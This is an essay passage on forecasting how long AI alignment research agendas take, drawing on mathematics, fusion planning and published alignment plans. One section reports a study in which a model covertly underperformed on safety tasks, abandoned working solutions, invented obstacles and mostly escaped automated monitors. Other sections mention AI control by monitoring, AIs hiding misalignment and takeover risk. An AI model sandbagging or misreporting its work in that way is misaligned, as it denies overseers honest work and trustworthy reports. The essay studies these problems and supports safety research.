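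The classification of finite simple groups is a favorable example of planning from a list, because Gorenstein wrote his plan 18 years after Richard Brauer proposed the basic approach, when several of the deepest theorems already existed. Alignment researchers who write a list today may be closer to Brauer's position in 1954 than to Gorenstein's in 1972. Historians also have more reason to study a plan that led to a famous theorem than one that failed. Finally, the plan itself probably shortened the work, because young mathematicians could pick a case from it and start. A list of subproblems can therefore speed up an agenda as well as help people estimate its difficulty.

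### The 1976 fusion plan

In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement*, a plan for building a fusion power plant. It listed the experiments and test reactors that engineers would need, and gave five schedules for different levels of funding. With the most money that researchers could use effectively, a demonstration plant would be running by 1990. Three smaller budgets would delay it to 1993, 1998 or 2005. With roughly constant funding, the country might never have one.

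Congress raised the budget for a few years and then let it shrink. By the 1990s the inflation-adjusted budget was well below even the lowest of the five paths. No demonstration plant opened by any of the four dates.

The plan made its dates conditional on funding that the physicists never received, so the missed dates are weak evidence about its estimates of how long the work would take. Without that condition, "fusion by 1990" sounds absurdly optimistic. But the dates might have been wrong even with full funding. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, which the government did build, was supposed to produce as much fusion power as it took to heat the fuel. In its best experiments, in 1994, it produced roughly a quarter as much, so at least some of the physics was harder than planners had hoped.

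The list included more than one way to hold the hot fuel in place, and here too money mattered more than physics. The government finished a large machine for one alternative, the magnetic mirror, in 1986 and shut it down before it ran any experiments. Fusion had several disjunctive routes in principle, but researchers could pursue only those the government would pay for.

The fusion plan is easier to check later than Gorenstein's forecast because a reader can compare the budget it assumed with the real one. An alignment group can copy this by writing "five years with 20 researchers and access to the largest models" instead of "five years". If the group ends up with six researchers, missing the date would not by itself show that the estimate was wrong. The condition has to be specific, though, because a group that can always blame a lack of money will never learn that its time estimates were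 too short.

### When AI does the research

All of these records come from research that people did, but alignment researchers now use AI systems for much of their work, and in some fields the old durations are already out of date. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled two other central conjectures of mathematical analysis. The models found it on October 18, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed a day later (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026).

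If conjectures have a half-life of 117 years, each has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being resolved in any one month. That rate no longer describes problems like this one. AI models are also solving smaller problems. The Decoder reports in *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* that, according to the mathematician Timothy Gowers, a model has twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. Estimating a new half-life would require counting the problems that models tried and failed to solve as well as those they solved. One way to do this is to fix a list of open problems now and record how many of them AI systems solve each year.

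The RAND ratios may stay useful for longer than the conjecture data, because actual and predicted times can shrink by the same proportion. Designs could still change halfway through a project even if the work went faster. But people can misjudge how much AI will help, as the developers in METR's study did, and this could raise or lower the ratio.

Evidence from AI research is less dramatic than the evidence from mathematics. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026). A month later, the DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor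 in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). AI's contribution may have grown in that month, or the index may be slow to show an effect that managers can already see. The October report rests on measurements, while the November remark is one executive's judgment, though a more recent one.

#### A separate speed-up for each part

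The proof and the DeepMind report are compatible if AI greatly speeds up some parts of research and barely affects others. In that case, an estimator who applies one speed-up to a whole agenda will get the wrong total. The estimator should still keep speed-ups separate from the original durations, but should estimate one for each part.

The table again uses the invented agenda on detecting deception. Its four subproblems are solved one after another and take 2.75 years each on average. The speed-ups are also invented.

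| Subproblem | Years without AI | Speed-up | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define deception precisely | 2.75 | 2 times | 1.4 |
| Find a way to measure it in a network | 2.75 | 10 times | 0.3 |
| Make the measurement work on large models | 2.75 | 3 times | 0.9 |
| Show that a system can't learn to evade it | 2.75 | 1.2 times | 2.3 |
| Total | 11 | 2.3 times | 4.9 |

The four speed-ups average about 4, which would suggest a total of 2.7 years. The correct total is 4.9 years, because the subproblems with small speed-ups take up most of the remaining time. The last subproblem was a quarter of the original work and is now almost half of what remains. Doubling its speed-up would save more than a year, compared with seven weeks for doubling the second subproblem's from 10 to 20.

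#### Parts that are hard to check

The local smoothing proof was a good task for AI partly because a computer can check it. A model can try many approaches, discard those that fail and return one that works, without anyone having to trust it. Checking was much harder for the classification of the finite simple groups. One reviewer of a 260-page paper admitted that he had "neither read nor followed all of the details". Mathematicians relied on trust in one another, and the gap in the quasithin case remained for more than 20 years.

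Suppose a subproblem takes people nine months to solve and three months to check. If AI makes solving ten times faster, the total falls from 12 months to 3.9, a speed-up of about 3. Even if solving took no time, the total speed-up could not exceed 4 unless checking also got faster. Checking might take longer than before if models produce many plausible answers that are mostly wrong.

Several parts of alignment have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. No program can check whether a definition of deception covers everything people should worry about. And if a system fails to evade a detector in a test, a more capable system might still succeed. An article in Physics World makes a related point about mathematics, that posing problems takes a broader range of skills than solving them. The Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle is already a conjecture, so AI might speed up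 work on it a great deal. AI will probably help less with mechanistic anomaly detection until somebody states it as a well-defined conjecture, which nobody has managed yet.

AI systems may become good at finding flaws in definitions and experiments, which would speed up checking. Researchers can also restate a vague subproblem so that a computer can check the answer, as long as the new version still covers what matters. An estimator should therefore consider how each subproblem's answer would be checked, and assume large speed-ups only where checking is quick and reliable.

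AI systems may also put less effort into safety research than into other work. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model matched coding tasks described as either safety research or capabilities research. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were labelled as safety research and about 16% when they were labelled as capabilities research. Staff had also seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, and OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed this. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

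The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, so the gap may be smaller for less troubling research. But the last subproblem in the invented agenda also requires this kind of evasion training, because researchers have to train systems to evade the detector before they can show that it is robust. If the gap were the same there, a speed-up measured on capabilities research would be about 1.6 times too high for that subproblem.

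Hidden underperformance can also distort an estimate of difficulty directly. If a model drops an approach that was working and reports an obstacle that doesn't exist, its users will think the subproblem is harder than it is. They may then lower their estimate of its chance of success or remove a good approach from the list. Before they do, they could give the task to a different model, or describe it without mentioning safety, and see whether the obstacle comes up again.

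## How published estimates for alignment agendas have fared

Alignment researchers have not finished anything on the scale of the classification of the finite simple groups, but a few have published a plan with a date or a probability, and some of them later wrote about their progress. These cases are too few to serve as a reference class, and most of the agendas are unresolved. Researchers who review their own forecasts in public are probably unusual, and agendas that people quietly abandoned left little to review. Without comparison groups, we also can't tell whether listing the subproblems improved anyone's forecast.

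The cases are more useful for finding out why forecasts and results came apart. There are at least five possible causes:

- a listed part takes longer than expected;
- the list lacks a necessary part;
- researchers solve the parts, but the solutions don't fit together;
- the researchers lose people, money, computing time or outside help;
- the researchers change the goal.

A slow part, a missing part or a bad fit suggests that the agenda was harder than it looked. A lost grant doesn't.

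### Better than even odds

John Wentworth has kept the longest public record of estimates. His agenda is largely an attempt to find concepts the field lacks. In *The Plan* (2021), he argued that researchers were confused about what an agent is. They couldn't say, for example, whether a bacterium has goals, or how to find the goals of a trained neural network. He planned to clear up this confusion and then build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. He gave the plan "better than a 50/50 chance of working in time". His median guess was that dangerously capable AI was 10 to 15 years away.

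The first item on Wentworth's roadmap was abstraction. An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most details but keeps what is useful for prediction. For example, the temperature of a gas summarizes the motion of its many molecules. Wentworth thinks that many different minds, including AI systems, will arrive at the same abstractions because of how the world is structured. If he is right, researchers might be able to find concepts such as "tree" or "human values" inside a network and check whether they match ours.

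Selection theorems, as he called them, came next. They would explain what kinds of systems evolution and training tend to produce, including why those systems divide into modules. He also wanted to repair some existing theorems about rational agents. Finally, the theory had to work on real systems, and he expected this step to take most of the effort.

Wentworth hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. He also expected alignment to go from a field in which researchers in 2021 didn't know which questions to ask to a mature field with a general roadmap and a set of tools about five years later. He called the second forecast crucial to his case for optimism.

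He estimated his odds as a whole instead of calculating them from the list. The five years came from "eyeballing the current rate of progress" and a gut feeling. He described two routes to a mature field, through abstraction or through selection theorems, but said his odds also included routes he hadn't described. He also said nobody knew "how to break the problem into subproblems".

He did allow for the planning fallacy in one estimate. If dangerous AI turned out to be close, he would stop doing theory and build the best system he could with what he knew. He expected this to take less than 12 months but set aside 18 to 24.

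### Eight years in two parts

A year later, in *The Plan* (2022), Wentworth wrote that he had privately expected the plan to take about eight years, with three for the core theory and five for making it work in practice. The two would overlap, with more of the theory near the beginning. This was his inside view, and he had published more cautious odds to allow for the planning fallacy and bad surprises.

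After the first year, he thought he was on schedule or slightly ahead. Theoretical work had gone considerably faster than he expected, and practical work slightly slower. He noted that this pattern can be a sign that a theory is becoming disconnected from reality, but thought the difference was too small to worry about yet.

Wentworth's estimate allowed three years for theory and five for practical work, so a delay in the practical work could easily cancel out faster progress on theory. If the theory took two years and the practical work took 20% longer than estimated, the total would still be eight years. If the practical work took twice as long as estimated, the total would be 12 years. After one year, Wentworth had little evidence about how long the practical work would take.

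The algorithms he had hoped to demonstrate "basically didn't happen". He and another researcher had tried to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, and failed. A more limited attempt on a small image-generating network worked quite well. But he had spent most of his time training new researchers, writing introductory arguments, and going to conferences and workshops, having accepted nearly every invitation in the first half of the year.

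This makes the missed date hard to interpret. Wentworth spent less time than planned on both theory and practice. The theory still went faster than planned, so his estimate of its working time may have been too high. The practical work may have been slow because it was difficult or because he wasn't doing much of it. A log of hours spent on each part would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

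He also changed his goal. In 2021 he wanted an AI that learned human values in full, but by 2022 he thought researchers should first find out which goals an AI's own concepts can express. One candidate was corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI lets people correct it. His daily work stayed the same because he thought all these goals required understanding abstraction. An estimate for a subproblem that many plans share can therefore remain useful after the goal changes.

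The 2022 update also included a forecast that was easier to check than the odds for the whole plan. Wentworth gave a 40% chance that within one to two years the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks. He expected this work to develop into the mature field he was counting on.

### Less help and a longer list

Wentworth restated the agenda in *The Plan* (2023). The aim was now to understand abstraction well enough to read a network's concepts reliably, pick a good goal from among them and redirect the network toward it. He split the work on abstraction into two lines, one on structure in the world and one on structure inside trained systems, and hoped a "grand theorem" would eventually connect them. At least four more subproblems would follow the theorem, including corrigibility and a theory of agents that copy themselves, and he said the list was incomplete.

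Wentworth also warned against splitting a problem in whatever way is convenient. In a conversation he recounts, one team has to pile up rocks and another has to test widgets, and the two coordinate only about office space. A member of the widget team proposes a machine that would shake the entire building, and the manager approves it because it doesn't affect how office space is allocated. Wentworth concluded that researchers have to study a problem to discover how it divides, because if they guess, important interactions will cross the boundaries they drew.

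By the end of 2023, Wentworth and a collaborator had a new mathematical tool, natural latents, which made the theory work for approximate abstractions as well as exact ones. They then spent three to four months trying to build an image editor with it. The editor would let a user change a meaningful part of a picture, such as the position of one person's head, by adjusting a neural network's internal concepts. They tried the easiest approach at every step, hoping for either a quick success or an informative failure, and got neither. Wentworth later called the project a major mistake. Several weeks of applying the theory to fluids also produced nothing notable.

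At the end of 2024 he put his chance of a good outcome below 50%, without giving an exact figure. The reason was that he had largely given up hope that the field would soon mature and that progress would speed up as a result, not the image editor or a more detailed list of subproblems. He now expected to do more of the work with his collaborator, and estimated that they would have to become three to four times as productive to be on track.

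That multiplier implies a large change from the original eight years. Wentworth thought dangerous AI might be about ten years away, or only two to three if the newest models could improve themselves. If being on track meant finishing within ten years, the remaining work would have taken the pair 30 to 40 years at their current pace. Yet when a reader asked whether putting the theory into practice had been harder than expected, he said it had been about as hard as he expected. The most likely explanation is that his 2021 odds depended heavily on other people's work, which he had not listed as a part with its own probability.

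Wentworth (2025) gave no new odds in his update and described the search for the next major result as "wide open, very exploratory". Natural latents were a first piece of the theory, and several questions remained about structure in the world. For instance, natural latents can help identify the variables in a scientific law, but they reveal little about how those variables are related. He understood structure inside trained systems even less.

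In 2022, Wentworth judged the theory to be ahead of a three-year schedule. Three years later, he was still looking for its next piece. This doesn't prove that the theory is late, because theory and practice were supposed to overlap. But each result had raised new questions, so in 2022 he was measuring progress against a growing list. Gorenstein had the same problem when he counted the finished pages of a proof whose length he didn't know.

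Readers disagree about how much the work has achieved. One told Wentworth that he wasn't making much progress given how close he had said he was. This reader thought Wentworth had generalized from too few examples and should first study particular concepts in detail, but said they hadn't followed the research closely since the summer of 2024. Another questioned one of the mathematical tools Wentworth planned to use, because it describes an idealized kind of learning that searches all possible solutions, whereas real networks improve by small local steps.

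Wentworth's five-year forecast falls due in December 2026, so his original odds cannot be scored yet. He usually publishes his updates near the end of the year, and none for 2026 seems to have appeared by December 5. In 2021 he added that he might have a workable set of ideas even if nobody else adopted them, but his description of the next step as wide open suggests that he did not have one yet.

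Having a list helped in one way, because the promised algorithms were a small part with a target date, and their absence gave a warning within months. But Wentworth did not change his overall estimate in response. He lowered his odds two years later because of something the list had never included as a separate part.

### Agendas that stopped early

*Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set OpenAI a four-year deadline for solving the main technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. The company planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it at scale with large amounts of computing power. The announcement listed three parts of this work: developing a training method that scales to tasks people can't evaluate, checking that the resulting system was aligned, and testing the whole process by deliberately training misaligned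 models. OpenAI promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. It said that success wasn't guaranteed, but gave no probability for the whole project or for any part.

The project's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the team never received the share of computing power OpenAI had promised it.

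The four years would have ended in July 2027. The team lasted less than a quarter of that time, so its end is almost no evidence about whether four years was a reasonable estimate for the technical work. Readers can tell this because the plan stated its resources in advance, as the 1976 fusion plan did. But the estimate also depended on the company continuing to support the team, and it included no probability for that. If a company has an 80% chance each year of continuing to support a project, the chance that it does so for four years is 41%.

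The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began a set of new research directions in 2017 and kept most of the results private. It still had support for the effort when it ended it. In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI reported that progress had been slow and that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the work to keep it as the main focus. MIRI had not published a full list of subproblems with dates or probabilities, so outsiders can't tell whether one part was too slow, a necessary idea was missing or the original estimate was low.

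A project at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does alignment experiments, had a much narrower goal. Its researchers wanted a language model that would continue stories without ever describing someone getting hurt. They trained a classifier to reject unsafe continuations, had people search for examples it missed, and retrained it on those. The 2022 paper *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* reported that this doubled the time people needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with a search tool.

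Redwood's original aim, however, had been a system with no failures that anyone could find, and *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published later that year, reported that the project had fallen well short. Failures still turned up in randomly chosen samples, and the repeated training had not made them rarer. The researchers didn't conclude that the method can't work, because poor choices in their training process could also explain the result. A project with a clear goal and a candid review can therefore still leave the cause of failure uncertain. The clear goal did at least make the failure visible, since the doubled search time would have met a vaguer goal such as "improve reliability".

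### Goals that are hard to score

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company aimed to be able to use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. It may be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met this goal, because researchers need some idea of how many problems their methods miss. They can estimate this by planting known problems in test models, but real ones may be harder to find. The deadline is also ambiguous, since "by 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of the year.

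Later in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on problems where it could measure progress on current models. Such changes make forecasts about "interpretability" hard to compare over time, since a team could seem to finish early by meeting the narrower goal. The change doesn't settle whether Amodei's forecast is right, because DeepMind is a different company with a different aim.

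A researcher can also carry out a plan without learning much about an agenda's difficulty. Steven Byrnes, who studies how human social instincts might inform AI alignment, publishes a review of his work most years. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he wrote that he had planned to spend the year applying what he knew about the brain directly to the alignment problem, and had done so. The plan specified an activity, so he could complete it whether or not he made progress on the problem. Reviews like these would be much better evidence about forecasting if each year's plan also listed a few intended results and the probability of achieving them.

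Some large changes in researchers' estimates are unrelated to finishing or dropping a subproblem. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability of human extinction caused by AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. His new figure assumed no further progress on alignment. He was estimating the danger rather than the success of an agenda, but an agenda may seem less necessary when the danger seems lower. A list of subproblems would not have captured this change, because the change concerns how much alignment work is needed.

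### The causes compared

The table lists each forecast or aim and the most likely cause of any gap between it and the outcome. For most of these agendas, the evidence about causes comes from the people who ran them.

| Forecast or aim | Parts listed | Result by early December 2026 | Likely cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth: algorithms ready by mid-2022 | One step in a longer roadmap | Not ready on time | Slow part, and time spent on other work |
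| Wentworth: a mature field in about five years | Abstraction and selection theorems, as two possible routes | He largely gave up hope of this in 2024 | Less outside help, and parts missing from the list |
| Wentworth: better than even odds of success in time | Theory and practice | Below 50% since 2024, but unresolved | Less outside help |
| Superalignment: solved in four years | Training method, validation and stress tests | OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months | Lost resources |
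| MIRI: research directions begun in 2017 | Mostly unpublished | Leaders had lost hope in them by 2020 | Unknown |
| Redwood: no failures that anyone could find | No separate forecasts | Failures remained | Slow part or unsuitable method |
| Anthropic: detect most model problems by 2027 | No separate forecasts | Unresolved | None yet |

Losing help, or never getting it, is the clearest cause in two of the agendas, perhaps partly because it is easier to observe than difficulty. Anyone can see that a team has closed, but it takes years to learn that a list of subproblems lacks a necessary idea. Lack of help is also a more comfortable explanation for researchers to give. Still, the pattern is a reason to include outside help and continued funding among the parts, each with its own probability, as the invented agenda on detecting deception did for the company's agreement.

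None of the gaps clearly came from solved parts that didn't fit together. This is only weak evidence that such mismatches are rare, because no agenda in the table got far enough to combine all its parts. Wentworth's image editor, an attempt to connect a piece of theory to a working product, came closest. It failed, and he couldn't tell from the failure what was wrong.

Lists of subproblems are probably incomplete more often than the table suggests. Wentworth and the Alignment Research Center both added to their lists as they worked, but a team that leaves an agenda in its first year has no chance to discover what its list left out.

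### A decade for alignment

A more recent proposal sets aside much more time for alignment. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the nonprofit AI Futures Project on July 9, 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026), is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In its announcement, the AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction.

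In the first stage of alignment work, companies build systems for controlling AIs they don't fully trust, by keeping them in secure data centers and having other AIs watch them. Researchers then try to make AIs as capable as the best human experts and also honest and cooperative. Development pauses at that level in the mid-2030s. Vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment to produce systems that people can understand much better or even prove safe.

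The length of the slowdown doesn't seem to come from adding up the time these stages would take. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the timing in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by what could go wrong if the slowdown lasted too long:

- The agreement could collapse. The START and New START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
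- A country might hide about 1.5% of its AI chips. The project calculates that a secret program using them would need somewhat more than a decade to produce a dangerous lead.
- Better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups train dangerous systems, which would make the agreement impossible to enforce.

Alexander also mentions other dangers that AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. All these considerations limit the time available without showing how much time alignment needs. If the agreement could safely last 15 years and alignment required 30, the same reasoning would still produce a plan of 15 years or less.

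The ten-year figure also predates the scenario. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, October 2025) had already described a Plan A with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work. Plan B had one to three years, and Plan C had only the two to nine months by which one company might lead its rivals. The length of each plan depended on political will, and the difficulty of alignment was the same in all of them.

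One of the scenario's supplements is a rough draft of an alignment roadmap. It is mainly for Plan C and assumes that a responsible company leads its competitors by 1 to 12 months. The roadmap divides the work into four phases, but each begins when AI reaches a certain capability or when people decide to pause or hand over control, so the phases don't add up to a decade. According to the roadmap, even if a company followed it, the most likely outcome would arguably still be that misaligned AI takes over.

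Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, discussed the time needed more directly in an interview recorded in July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He gave several reasons why a few months would not be enough. A capable AI might hide its misalignment until it was too late to fix, researchers might have to stop and restart training several times on the way to superintelligence, and safety measures could slow each round of training. He said these delays would add up, but didn't say how many restarts he expected or how long each would take. He also argued from the outside view that most things take more than three months.

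Kokotajlo was not sure that ten years would be enough, and thought it probably wouldn't be if only people did the research. But he found it plausible that researchers could solve the problem in a few years if they had a billion honest, human-level AIs that thought 100 times as fast as people. That estimate depends on people first making AIs they can trust with alignment research. This step is much of the difficulty, and he gave no separate duration or probability for it.

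In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth argued that people's own understanding of alignment limits how much of the research they can hand to AI, which is an objection to relying on this step. He compared them to a client who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. A more capable expert would not help much, because the client doesn't know what to ask for and can't recognize a good answer. In its plan, the AI Futures Project tries to reduce this problem by having independently trained AIs check one another and giving people years to examine the results. Whether that is enough may depend on how many parts of alignment are easy to check.

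The 2040 date is hard to treat as a forecast, because the plan allows the pause to continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved. Alexander suggests that the world could wait until 2100 if the AIs of the time advised it. The project gives the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. Together, these figures imply a chance of about 4–17% that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. But that range reflects war and other dangers as well as misalignment, so it is not an estimate of how hard alignment is.

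Some readers want a much longer delay. In the discussion of the announcement, one commenter favored using the time to enhance human intelligence, and guessed that they mainly disagreed with Kokotajlo about how hard alignment is. To argue about that directly, both sides would need to estimate how long producing trustworthy AI researchers will take and how long those AIs will then need to finish the work. A plan that pauses in the mid-2030s and ends in 2040 is too short if the first step alone could take ten years, but if that step takes two, most of the decade is available to absorb delays.
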